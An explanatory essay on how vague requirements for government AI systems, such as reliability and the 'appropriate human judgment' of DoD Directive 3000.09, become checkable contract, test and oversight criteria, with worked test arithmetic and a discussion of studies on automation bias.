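# How Vague Requirements for AI Systems Become Checkable Procurement Criteria

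## From a stated property to a contract check

Laws, executive orders and defense directives say that AI systems bought by governments should be explainable, traceable, reliable or subject to appropriate human judgment, and more recent ones add truth-seeking and controllability. Legislators and senior officials choose these terms, but the company that builds the system receives them only through a series of further documents that lead to a contract, an inspection and a payment.

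A contract can enforce only what someone can check. Here, a requirement counts as a checkable criterion if two competent inspectors, given the same evidence, would reach the same verdict on it. "The system shall be reliable" is too vague, because the inspectors may disagree about how often the system may fail, on which tasks and for which users. A checkable requirement would be "The system shall complete 299 trials from the agreed test set without a failure." Much of the difficulty in buying AI is in turning a word like "reliable" into such a test and knowing how much of the word's meaning the test covers.

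### The chain from directive to payment

Someone with political authority first states the property an AI system should have, as the US Department of Defense (DoD) does in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapon systems. Standards bodies and technical agencies then write requirements that many buyers can cite. In the European Union, anyone who follows some of these, called harmonised standards, is presumed to comply with the law. The office that needs the system writes a specification, and a contracting officer, the official who can commit the government's money, puts it into a contract.

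| Link | Who writes | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Law or directive | Legislature, president or department head | Auditors, courts and legislators, who look at the agency's conduct |
| Standard | Standards body or government technical office | The supplier itself or an outside assessor |
| Specification | The office responsible for technical requirements | Its engineers, who confirm that each requirement has a verification |
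| Contract clause | Contracting officer | Government quality staff, often at the supplier's plant |
| Acceptance | Contracting officer, or an office acting for that officer | The same official, on the inspection evidence |
| Payment | Contracting officer, through the contract's price terms | The agency, which can withhold or reduce the amount |

The lower half of the table follows the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for US federal purchasing, which is being revised. In *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (September 2026), the law firm Wiley counted eight of twelve planned rulemakings under way and found no date for the final rules. Meanwhile, nearly all agencies are working from interim texts.

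Part 46 of the interim text, *FAR Overhaul*, covers quality. Acceptance is the act by which the government takes ownership of goods or approves services, and it ordinarily acknowledges that they conform to the contract. The contracting officer should reject whatever does not conform in all respects, and ordinarily gives the supplier a chance to correct it at no extra charge. The officer can sometimes accept a seriously deficient item for reasons of economy or urgency, but needs technical advice that the item is safe and will do its job, the agreement of the office that wrote the requirements, and a lower price or some other consideration. If the officer accepts an item on condition of later repair, the money withheld should generally cover the repair. A late rejection can become acceptance by operation of law.

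All of these remedies depend on a nonconformance, a gap between what the contract requires and what the supplier delivered. An officer will struggle to show such a gap if the contract asks for a "trustworthy" system but gives no criterion for trustworthiness.

The rules on who inspects are an awkward fit for AI. Part 46 defines a complex item as one whose quality characteristics are not wholly visible in the end product, so the buyer has to establish conformance progressively through measurements and controls. A trained model fits this definition because nobody can tell how it will behave by examining the delivered file. For complex or critical items, agencies must require higher-level quality standards such as ISO 9001, a general standard for quality management, and DoD applies these in addition to standard inspection. But for commercial products, the government must rely on the supplier's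 existing quality system instead of doing its own testing before delivery, unless in-process inspection is customary in that market. For commercial services, the supplier does all the testing before delivery. An agency that buys a language model as a commercial service therefore depends heavily on tests that the vendor chose and ran. No contract may remove the agency's right to inspect, but that right is of limited use if the agency lacks the staff or access to exercise it. If a defect would cause only small losses, or the supplier has a good record, the contracting officer may accept a certificate of conformance in place of inspection at the supplier's plant. This is close to self-attestation, in which a supplier declares that it complies.

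### Pairing each requirement with a verification

Military buyers follow strict rules for writing requirements that predate AI procurement by decades. DoD's *MIL-STD-961E* sets the format of defense specifications. It dates from August 2003, and EverySpec's page for it lists four later changes, the newest from July 2020. A specification in this format has six sections. Section 3 contains the requirements, and Section 4 contains the verifications, which are the inspections that show whether a delivered item meets those requirements.

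In the 2003 text, DoD tells authors to avoid vague terms and to state each requirement so that someone can define an objective way to verify it. The wording must give "a definitive basis for acceptance or rejection", and each paragraph may address only one requirement. Every requirement must be necessary, measurable, achievable and verifiable. Read strictly, that last rule would exclude a bare demand for explainability from a defense specification.

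Verification can take four routes. Suppose an agency is buying a system that reads scanned benefit claims and sorts out the incomplete ones.

- Inspection, which DoD calls examination, means looking, handling and simple gauging. An inspector opens the interface and confirms that a stop button is there.
- Analysis uses models, simulations, calculations or diagrams as evidence. An engineer calculates from the design that the system can handle the expected volume of claims in a day.
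- Demonstration means operating the item in specific scenarios. A clerk presses the stop button during a run, and the run halts.
- Test applies scientific procedures to determine a property. The agency feeds in claims with known answers and counts the errors.

GlobalSpec's *System Verification*, an engineering text, distinguishes a requirement, which governs the product, from its verification requirement, which governs the process of proving that the product meets it. The text recommends a matrix that matches each requirement in Section 3 with one or more verification requirements in Section 4. If a row has no entry in the second column, nobody has worked out how to check that requirement. The matrix reveals this before the contract exists, when the wording is still easy to change.

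DoD also prefers performance specifications, which state the required result and how to verify it, over detail specifications, which prescribe materials or methods. This leaves suppliers free to find better methods. It also makes the test more important, because the buyer no longer controls how the supplier achieves the result.

### Services and the surveillance plan

Access to a model on the vendor's computers is more like a service than a delivered object, and the vendor can change the model after the contract begins. Service contracts use two documents to manage continuing performance. Under Part 37 of *FAR Overhaul*, which DoD ordered its contracting officers to use from February 1, 2026, a performance-based contract must contain a performance work statement. This describes the outcome rather than the method and, "to the maximum extent practicable", includes meaningful and measurable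 performance standards. The second document, the quality assurance surveillance plan, should list the work that needs monitoring and how to monitor it. Part 46 advises agencies to prepare the plan together with the statement of work, so that they consider how to observe an outcome when they specify it.

The work statement might require the claims reader to sort 98% of pages correctly each month, and the plan might have agency staff re-read a random sample of 400 pages. The contracting officer can also assign a value to each task in advance, as a basis for any later price reduction.

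Part 37 weakens this in two ways. The phrase about practicability lets an agency omit a measurable standard where it finds none, and the supplier may propose the standards in response to a general statement of the agency's objectives. The agency must then evaluate whether the proposed standards meet its needs and write the standards and assessment methods into the contract. But a buyer who could not define the property is poorly placed to judge the seller's definition. DAU's *Acquisition of Services*, guidance from the Pentagon's training university for procurement staff, calls defining requirements the most important and most difficult part of buying services.

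### Four forms a vague property can take

A property like "reliable" can enter the chain in four forms, and the choice among them decides what the buyer can later enforce.

A **measured result** is a number from a test, such as the claims reader sorting at least 99% of pages correctly. A **design feature** is a function the system must have, such as passing any illegible page to a human clerk. A **record** is a document or log, such as a monthly list of every known error with the model version that produced it. An **approval step** is a sign-off by a named official. For example, the agency's chief information officer must sign before the system handles real claims.

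Any of these can be a checkable criterion for reliability, but a system could satisfy the last three while sorting half its pages wrongly. They still have some value, because the log lets someone discover the problem and the feature limits the damage. A measured result comes nearest to the property itself, but it covers only the conditions of the test.

The forms also go in different documents. In DoD's format, results and features belong in the specification, while requirements to deliver data or keep records must go in the contract instead. If a buyer leaves a report off the contract's data list, the buyer has not ordered it. Approval steps mostly bind the agency's own officials, so skipping one may breach a directive without giving the agency a claim against the supplier.

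### Working the example of "reliable"

Suppose the agency wants to be 95% confident that the success rate is at least 99%. How many trials does the simplest test, which allows no failures, require?

Take a system that only just misses the requirement, with a true success rate a hair under 99%. Its chance of passing one trial is about 0.99, its chance of passing two in a row is 0.99 × 0.99, and its chance of passing n in a row is 0.99^n. The agency wants such a system to slip through no more than 5% of the time, so it solves

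0.99^n = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

and rounds up to 299 trials. In general, for a required success rate R and a confidence level C,

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R), rounded up.

When the permitted failure rate p = 1 − R is small, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p. Since ln(0.05) ≈ −3, the formula simplifies to n ≈ 3/p. A run of n trials without a failure therefore supports the claim, at 95% confidence, that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. For example, 300 trials without a failure support a rate below 1 in 100. Supporting a rate below 1 in a million takes about three million trials, which rules out relying on testing alone for many safety-critical uses.

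The 95% means that a system at or below 99% would produce a clean run at most one time in twenty. It is not the probability that a system with a clean run is good enough, because that also depends on how good such systems tend to be.

Suppliers also risk failing the test with a good system. A system that succeeds 99.9% of the time, with a tenth of the failure rate the contract allows, still has about a 26% chance of at least one failure in 299 trials. Allowing one failure reduces this risk, but the agency then needs 473 trials for the same confidence. Retesting creates the opposite risk, that a system eventually passes by chance. Suppliers can ordinarily correct and resubmit a system, and a supplier who resubmitted an unchanged 99% system ten times would have roughly a 40% chance of at least one run without failures. The criterion therefore has to set the number of attempts or require new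 evidence of a repair.

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and that they resemble real use. Trials are independent if, given the success rate, one result doesn't help predict the next. Testing a model on 299 near-copies of one claim form is closer to running a single trial. If the test set contains clean, typed English forms but the public sends in creased, handwritten ones in several languages, 299 successes establish the success rate only for clean, typed English forms, and testing more forms of the same kind doesn't fix this.

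### Proxies and construct validity

The test set of typed forms is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the property the buyer wants. Social scientists have long used proxies, and *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought their methods to computing. The paper calls an abstraction that nobody can observe directly, such as teacher effectiveness, a construct, and the procedure that turns it into numbers its operationalization. Some US school districts measure teacher effectiveness through changes in pupils' test scores. COMPAS, a risk tool in the US justice system, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, although an arrest depends on what the police do as well as what the person does.

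Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the property it is named for. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven components. *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020), a study of search rankings, describes three of them: whether the measure looks plausible (face validity), whether it agrees with other measures of the same thing (convergent validity), and what else it picks up (discriminant validity). *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), on language models as judges of other models' output, describes three more: whether the measure covers all relevant aspects of the construct (content validity), predicts related observable outcomes (predictive validity), and supports known hypotheses about the construct (hypothesis validity). The seventh, consequential validity, concerns the effects of using the measure. The typed forms fail on content validity, and a buyer could test their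 predictive validity by comparing scores at acceptance with error counts six months later.

A criterion can be checkable and still invalid. Jacobs and Wallach describe a case that Human Rights Watch reported from Britain's Universal Credit benefits system, which measured a claimant's monthly income over a rolling one-month window. Someone paid £1,000 on March 30 and another £1,000 on April 29 could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits as a result, even though two inspectors with the same bank records would have agreed on the figure.

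Sometimes the problem starts earlier, with the construct itself. Jacobs and Wallach treat fairness as essentially contested, meaning that people understand it in different and even conflicting ways. A dispute over which fairness metric to use may therefore really be about values. If a directive leaves such a word undefined, whoever later picks the metric makes a policy decision, and that person may be an engineer at the supplier.

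Proxies also get worse with use. In the simplest measurement model, a reading equals the true value plus an error. If the errors are unbiased, the average of many readings converges on the true value. Jacobs and Wallach give an example where the errors are biased. People on dating websites overstate their height, probably on purpose, and men do so more often and by more than women. Averaging more profiles would not remove the exaggeration.

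When payment depends on a test score, a supplier has a motive to raise the score even if the system doesn't improve. The score reflects the property the buyer wants, but also other factors, such as familiarity with the style of the test items. Before money depends on the score, nobody works on those other factors, and the score may track the property quite well. Afterward, a supplier can raise the score by improving the system or by tuning it to the test, and competition favors whichever costs less per point. If tuning is cheaper, scores rise while the property stays the same, and the score becomes a worse measure of the property. Economists call this Goodhart's law. It can happen without any dishonesty, as long as engineers work toward the score in the contract. A buyer can slow the process by keeping test items secret, drawing new ones for each delivery, and checking scores against failures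 in service, but each of these costs money, and the supplier is still paid for the score.

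## Appropriate human judgment in the US weapons directive

Directive 3000.09 sets the Pentagon's rules for developing, buying and using weapons with autonomous functions. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012, and Kathleen Hicks, who later held the same post, reissued it in January 2023. The directive covers armed drones, guided missiles that pick targets automatically and similar weapons, but not cyber weapons, mines or unarmed vehicles. Its central rule, in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is that designers must build these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

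The 2023 text uses that phrase five times but never defines it. The glossary has 17 entries, among them "failure", "fielding" and "operator", but none for "judgment" or "appropriate". The missing definition matters most in the senior review that some weapons must pass. Before development begins, three senior officials must verify that the design allows appropriate levels of human judgment. Before the weapon enters service, three officials must verify that demonstrations have shown the same thing. Both checks only restate the requirement, so two competent reviewers with the same test reports could reach different verdicts.

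The rule also concerns what a design permits, so a weapon can comply even if the commander never exercises the judgment it allows. A separate paragraph requires people who authorize or operate these weapons to act with "appropriate care" and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. This ties them to existing law, but the directive again leaves "appropriate" undefined.

The directive is much more exact about which weapons count as autonomous. An autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets after activation without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous one engages only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A missile fired at a particular column of enemy tanks is semi-autonomous, because the column counts as a specific group. A missile sent to find and destroy any tank of a certain model is autonomous, because a model does not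 count as a specific group. The central rule applies to both kinds of weapon, but the senior review applies only to some autonomous weapons.

### What an inspector can check

The duties around the central rule are more concrete, and together they cover all four forms a vague property can take.

| Duty in the 2023 text | Form | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Test hardware and software under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts | Measured result | The pass mark |
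| Keep an engagement within the intended time and area, or else stop or ask the operator | Design feature | How often the weapon may fail to do so |
| Give trained operators an interface they readily understand, with feedback on the system's status | Design feature | How well they must understand it |
| Provide clear procedures to activate and deactivate functions | Design feature | How quickly deactivation must work |
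| Certify that operators have had training | Record | What they can do afterward |
| Complete a legal review, preliminary before development and full before fielding | Record | Whether another lawyer would agree |
| Obtain three senior approvals before development and three before fielding | Approval step | The level of judgment the officials should insist on |

The required tests would produce measured results, but the directive sets no pass mark. Tests and training must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected and that failures are rare and limited in effect. The glossary defines minimizing failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, so a weapon need not reach the lowest possible risk by never firing. The numbers have to be set elsewhere, and the directive makes the under secretary for research and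 engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Even with a threshold, showing that a weapon meets it would take many trials, and a realistic trial against a thinking opponent costs far more than testing a claims reader on a form.

The same under secretary oversees "concrete, testable requirements" for every part of a weapon that does not use AI. For the AI, the under secretary and the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer must write testable requirements that implement the department's five ethical principles, which call for AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The drafters evidently knew that someone would have to translate these words into requirements before anyone could test them, but the directive does not include those requirements.

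The design features are closer to checkable criteria. An inspector can follow the deactivation procedure on a delivered weapon and see whether the function stops. A tester can set a time limit and a boundary, push the weapon past both, and see whether it ends the engagement or requests instructions. But these features don't guarantee that a person can stop an attack. Only an "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon must let an operator end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, and the Department of Defense does not require every autonomous weapon to be operator-supervised.

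Records are easy to audit but provide less evidence of how the weapon is used. The armed services must certify that operators have been trained to exercise appropriate levels of judgment. An auditor can confirm that the certificate exists and who signed it, but not whether the operator would question a wrong target under pressure. Department guidance must also require program offices to document any finding that a weapon needs no senior review, so an auditor can at least reconstruct how a weapon came to be exempt.

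The approval step is the firmest part of the directive. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. Each time, the officials verify seven points, including testing plans or results, the legal review and safeguards against tampering. Anyone with access to the file can check for the signatures, but a signature shows only that an official was satisfied, and the department, not the supplier, must obtain it.

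### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) stated the central rule in almost the same words. Hicks's reissue mostly changed the procedure around it.

One addition is a flowchart that helps program offices decide whether a weapon needs senior review. A weapon follows the ordinary acquisition route if an earlier approval already covers it, if it will serve only as a semi-autonomous weapon, if it is an operator-supervised defense against attacking equipment, or if it uses only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment. Any other weapon goes to the senior officials. Two program managers would usually reach the same answer, although the question about earlier approval depends on whether a modified weapon differs "substantially" from the approved one. The flowchart makes the need for a review checkable, but it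 contains no question about human judgment.

The reissue also created the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, with members from the policy, acquisition, research, legal, testing and AI offices and from the Joint Staff. The group supports the senior reviewers and, on request, advises the armed services on whether a weapon needs review and what problems the review may raise. It can make decisions more consistent but has no power to approve or reject a weapon.

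The 2023 directive widened the exemptions from senior review. Under the 2012 version, operator-supervised weapons were exempt if they defended crewed bases or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks and did not select humans as targets. The 2023 version keeps that exemption for "materiel" (equipment) targets and extends it to networked defenses, in which the weapon may be some distance from the base it protects. It also exempts weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Exempt weapons skip only the senior review and must still allow appropriate levels of human judgment.

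The 2023 directive dropped one of the most testable sentences in the 2012 version. That sentence required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that they would not choose new targets by themselves if they lost communications. An inspector could have checked this by jamming the link. Under the 2023 text, a weapon meant to select its own targets after losing its link would have an autonomous mode and would generally need senior review, so officials would decide whether to allow what the 2012 design rule had prohibited for this class of weapon.

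Both the 2012 and 2023 versions of the directive let the deputy secretary of defense waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but the 2023 version makes a waiver easier to request. The 2012 version had the two under secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs make the request, while the 2023 version lets any one of four officials make it. The 2012 version also said that a waiver could not cover the legal review, and the 2023 waiver clause drops that exception. The armed services still have a separate duty to conduct legal reviews, which the waiver clause does not mention, so a waived weapon should still get one, but this now has to be inferred from two parts of the directive.

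Under the 2023 directive, reviewers must now also consider risks to people and objects that are not targets, and the limits on an engagement cover area as well as time. Technologies and data sources must now be transparent to, auditable by and explainable by the relevant staff. The 2023 version also replaces the 2012 promise that testing and training would "ensure" proper functioning with one of "sufficient confidence", which is the most that testing can provide. The reissue dropped "human" before "operator", but this changed little because the glossary defines an operator as a person.

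### The dispute over "appropriate"

One argument for leaving "appropriate" open is that the directive covers a wide range of weapons. A ship's defensive gun may have only seconds to stop a salvo of missiles, too little time for a sailor to approve each shot. A drone that searches for vehicles over several hours leaves time for a person to look at each target. A single rule for both would either disable the gun or require too little of the drone's operator. In a paper for United Nations talks in 2018, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term and said there was no "fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment". Another reason is that technology changes. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who had the task of updating the directive in 2022, said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that the drafters meant it to adapt to new technologies.

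After the 2023 reissue, Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, objected that the phrase falls short of "meaningful human control", the standard it wants countries to adopt. A military that decides for itself what is appropriate can approve a weapon that leaves people very little say over whom it attacks. The Pentagon's position, already set out in the 2018 paper, is that control is the wrong thing to measure. An operator who presses a button by reflex whenever the machine recommends a strike has full control of the weapon but exercises hardly any judgment.

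This reply is a good argument against treating a button as proof of judgment, but it doesn't answer the complaint about vagueness. "Meaningful" is just as vague until someone defines it. Weapons vary too much for one level of judgment to suit them all, but that is no reason to leave the level unstated for each weapon. The directive doesn't require it, but at the first approval reviewers could write down what a commander must know and decide before using a particular weapon in a particular setting, and then test for it before fielding.

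Scholars interviewed by the Small Wars Journal (2026) disagreed more about the consequences of the phrase's vagueness than about whether it is vague. Tsotniashvili said that ambiguity "serves the interest of those deploying these systems". Lushenko pointed out that human oversight becomes harder to define if designers can build some of the checks into the weapon itself, because part of the human contribution then comes long before any battle.

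Official accounts of the phrase also differ. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises Congress, takes human judgment to mean broader involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and says this does not require manual control. It also says US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. The 2023 text supports the broader reading of human judgment because reviewers look for judgment in the weapon's "planning and employment processes", words that Carter's version lacked.

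A Defense Department official gave NOTUS a different account in 2026, saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. Neither version of the directive uses the phrase "in the loop", and the directive sets out how weapons that attack without further operator input can be approved. A commander might, for example, send a drone to search a ten-kilometer square for one hour and strike any air-defense radar it finds. On the Congressional Research Service's reading, the commander may have exercised appropriate judgment by choosing the place, time and type of target. If "in the loop" means that a person approves each strike, as many listeners would assume, the official's statement is false for this drone. If it means only that a person launched the drone, the statement is true, but the public learns little from it about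 what happens after launch.

Allied governments have chosen similar words. British policy, which the Ministry of Defence's rulebook JSP 936 puts into practice, calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This involvement can be live supervision or limits that people set before the weapon operates. JSP 936 also relies on an approval step, with named senior officers who answer for the responsible use of AI in their organizations. NATO's 2021 principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", almost the same words as the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principle, and require clear human responsibility. They also require that people be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The British and NATO texts, like the US directive, are firmer about who is responsible and how to switch a system off than about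 how much judgment is enough.

### Congress spells the phrase out

So far, Congress has mostly asked for information. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon must notify the defense committees within 30 days of changing the directive and report each year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 defense act also requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of waivers. Congress can learn from these records how often officials approve a weapon or waive the review, but not what level of human judgment they accepted.

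The Senate's draft defense act for fiscal 2027 would do more. The requirement for appropriate judgment "has lacked a clear definition", as Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, put it, and section 1647 of the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) tries to supply the missing content. It would require weapons to

- let operators supervise them during a mission;
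- include a way to intervene in or end the use of force at every stage;
- have fail-safes that allow manual control when an enemy jams, deceives or attacks the system;
- tell operators enough about the system's status and decision logic for them to understand and control it;
- keep records of target selection, decision logic and operators' actions, so that investigators can review an engagement afterward; and
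- operate within the law, the rules of engagement and department policy.

The first four are design features and the fifth is a record, and an inspector could check most of them. The bill would also require personnel to actually exercise appropriate levels of judgment, whereas the directive's central rule requires only that the design allow it. Operators would take regular proficiency tests in identifying targets manually and could report concerns about a weapon or its interface without fear of reprisal. A central repository, modeled on aviation safety reporting, would collect failures and near misses.

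Two qualifiers weaken the six duties. All six apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", and the duties on supervision, termination and fail-safes apply only "when appropriate given system design". The second qualifier relies on "appropriate", the undefined word that the duties are meant to define. It also means that a weapon's design can determine which duties apply. For example, a supplier who builds a weapon with no communications link after launch could argue that supervision is not appropriate for that design.

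The bill also sorts weapons into two "levels of human judgment" according to risk. A Level 1 weapon poses little or no danger to people if it fails, and a Level 2 weapon poses moderate to high danger. Neither level specifies how much a person must know, decide or approve. In practice, the levels differ in testing, with a long list of requirements that applies in full to Level 2 and only where relevant to Level 1. The committee based its section on the Coons–Reed text before the U.S. Senate (2026), which had the two levels but did not mention "ultimate human responsibility" alongside them. The committee took that phrase from Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), which defines it as a commander's or operator's ability to understand the weapon's context, to supervise or stop it, and to ensure compliance with the law. The ability to supervise or stop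 the weapon is subject to the same qualification about system design.

In some places the U.S. Senate bill would require less than the directive does. It would exempt some weapons, such as supervised defenses against massed attacks, from its judgment requirement as well as its review. The directive requires three approvals for each weapon, while under the bill one under secretary, or someone the secretary of defense designates, would verify it in consultation with the vice chairman. However, a verification would expire after three years, while the directive sets no expiry date. The bill defines autonomous weapons more narrowly than the directive does. A weapon would not count as autonomous solely because it guides itself in the final approach to a class of target that an operator chose before launch. Under the directive, choosing a class of target is not enough to make a weapon semi-autonomous,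 so some missiles that now count as autonomous might fall outside the law. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, calls the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means a critical gap and favors updating the directive's definitions over replacing them.

Enforcement would depend heavily on the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation, who would have to ensure that the weapons work in realistic conditions. Liang notes that the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Detailed test requirements are less useful if the office lacks the staff to oversee the tests.

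The bill is not law. The last recorded action was on June 15, 2026, when the Senate Armed Services Committee reported it and the Senate placed it on the calendar. NOTUS later found that it had not reached the floor. The House committee approved a shorter version on June 5, which would require the Pentagon to update the directive with many of the same issues in mind but leave more of the detail to the department.

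The directive is also due to change. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days from June 5 to update it. *Trump's AI mandate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece from the week the deadline ran out in early September, still treated the update as pending. No revised text appears to have become public by December 2, 2026, so the January 2023 version is the latest available. Appropriate human judgment remains a department policy that the department can rewrite, until Congress puts the phrase into law.

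## Testing whether human judgment is exercised

A signature or a log entry can show that a person approved a strike, but not whether that person weighed the evidence or would have refused if the recommendation had been wrong. Directive 3000.09 requires only that a weapon's design allow people to exercise judgment, and civilian rules on human oversight often require even less.

Green (2021) reviewed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by a machine, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input without defining the word. According to Green, the evidence suggests that people mostly cannot do the oversight these policies assign to them, and the policies let vendors and agencies escape responsibility when an algorithm does harm. Green proposes requiring an agency to produce empirical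 evidence that its proposed oversight works, and to win public approval, before it adopts an algorithm. Policy has not moved far in that direction. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) reports that a human in the loop is becoming the default safeguard in US proposals, from the White House's national AI framework to state bills.

### Automation bias

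The main reason to doubt that a human reviewer adds much is automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a machine's advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) divides it into errors of commission, in which the operator follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which the operator fails to act because the machine raised no alert. The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, in which people reject advice they should have taken.

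Automation bias can get worse as a system becomes more accurate. If a system is right 99 times in 100, an operator who checks every recommendation will almost always find nothing wrong, and has less and less reason to keep checking. A 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. Nearly 60 countries have endorsed a declaration on military AI that calls for training against automation bias, and the EU's AI Act mentions it in its article on human oversight.

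The standard military example comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when US Patriot air-defense batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On March 23 a crew fired on a British Tornado that the system had classified as a missile homing in on the battery's radar, and killed both airmen. On April 2 another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Britain's Ministry of Defence, in its 2004 summary of the Tornado inquiry, found that the crew had about one minute to decide and that their training had not focused on identifying false alarms. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. Other causes were overly broad criteria for classifying missiles and, probably, a failure of the Tornado's identification signal. Having a crew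 at each battery did not prevent the shootings.

The reverse happened in 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output. This crew would have scored well on a test that rewarded operators simply for disagreeing with the machine.

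### An experiment with West Point cadets

There is little controlled evidence on soldiers. Kahn and colleagues, who include Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who worked on the directive, describe their study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. In May 2025 they gave an aircraft-recognition task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point. After five practice rounds, each cadet saw ten aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide from the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. In most rounds the cadet then received advice and could change the answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right, whether it came from an AI or a human analyst, and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing. They compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under, from nine countries,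 who had done the same task in 2022.

The useful results come from the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. When the AI was wrong in these rounds, cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of switching to the AI's answer (95% interval 4.4% to 12.1%), and civilians had an 18.2% chance (15.0% to 21.3%), according to the statistical model. The paper's headline rates, 3.9% and 9.0%, are lower because their denominator includes all the easier rounds with AI advice, even those in which the advice was right.

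The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. This figure seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer, because it is based on about as many trials as there were easier rounds with AI advice. If so, a cadet who answered correctly and kept that answer after the AI agreed would count as averse to algorithms. A contract that used this measure would have to specify which trials count, and the sensible choice is those in which the advice contradicts the operator's first answer.

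Cadets also seem to have considered what they were told about the source's testing. They changed their answers in 8.5% of trials after advice from a source described as well tested, and in 4.6% when the source was described as still in testing. Whether the source was an AI or a person hardly mattered. Civilians changed their answers at almost the same rate under both descriptions of the testing (11.7% and 11.4%).

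The study can't establish that military training explains the difference between the two groups. The surveys were three years apart, and the cadets were volunteers. The cadets also got 77% of practice images right, against 52% for the civilians, who were close to chance and so had good reason to defer. The model adjusts for practice scores, but this may not fully account for the difference in skill. The study probably also understates over-trust, because the advice was wrong about half the time, and operators of a dependable system would have far less reason to doubt it. It did not measure errors of omission.

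In an earlier study of 9,000 adults, Horowitz and Kahn found that automation bias follows a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge are the most overconfident. A short course might therefore make some operators more prone to automation bias, and the training certificates that the directive requires would not show this.

### What a tester could measure

Time per decision is the easiest quantity to log. US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, which began on February 28, 2026, according to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. One person reviewing 1,000 targets in that time would have had 86 seconds for each. Twenty people sharing the work without a break would have had about 29 minutes. These are calculations, not reported review times, and planners may have prepared many of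 the targets in advance, but the figures show why a requirement should count reviewer-minutes per recommendation at peak load. A minimum time makes reflexive approval harder, but it doesn't show that reviewers used the time to think.

Override rates are a closer measure of judgment. Let H be the share of wrong recommendations that operators override and F the share of right ones they override. An operator who overrides 60% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones has an H − F of 55 percentage points. One who overrides 60% of all recommendations catches just as many errors, but H − F is zero because the overrides don't depend on whether the machine was right. A contract therefore needs a minimum for H and a maximum for F. The proficiency tests in the Senate's draft defense bill would have operators identify targets manually, which measures neither H nor F.

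Measuring H requires knowing which recommendations are wrong, and the practical way to know is to plant errors. Airports have done this for years with software that inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of real luggage and records whether the screener notices. A military version would have to run in simulation, or with a block that stops the system from sending planted targets to a weapon.

Testers can also check whether operators know the system's limits by asking them to predict which cases it will get wrong and comparing the predictions with its record. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data published in 2024 on Maven, the US military's AI targeting software. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. The software may well have improved since, but an operator who knew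 those figures should have been far more suspicious of an identification made through cloud cover.

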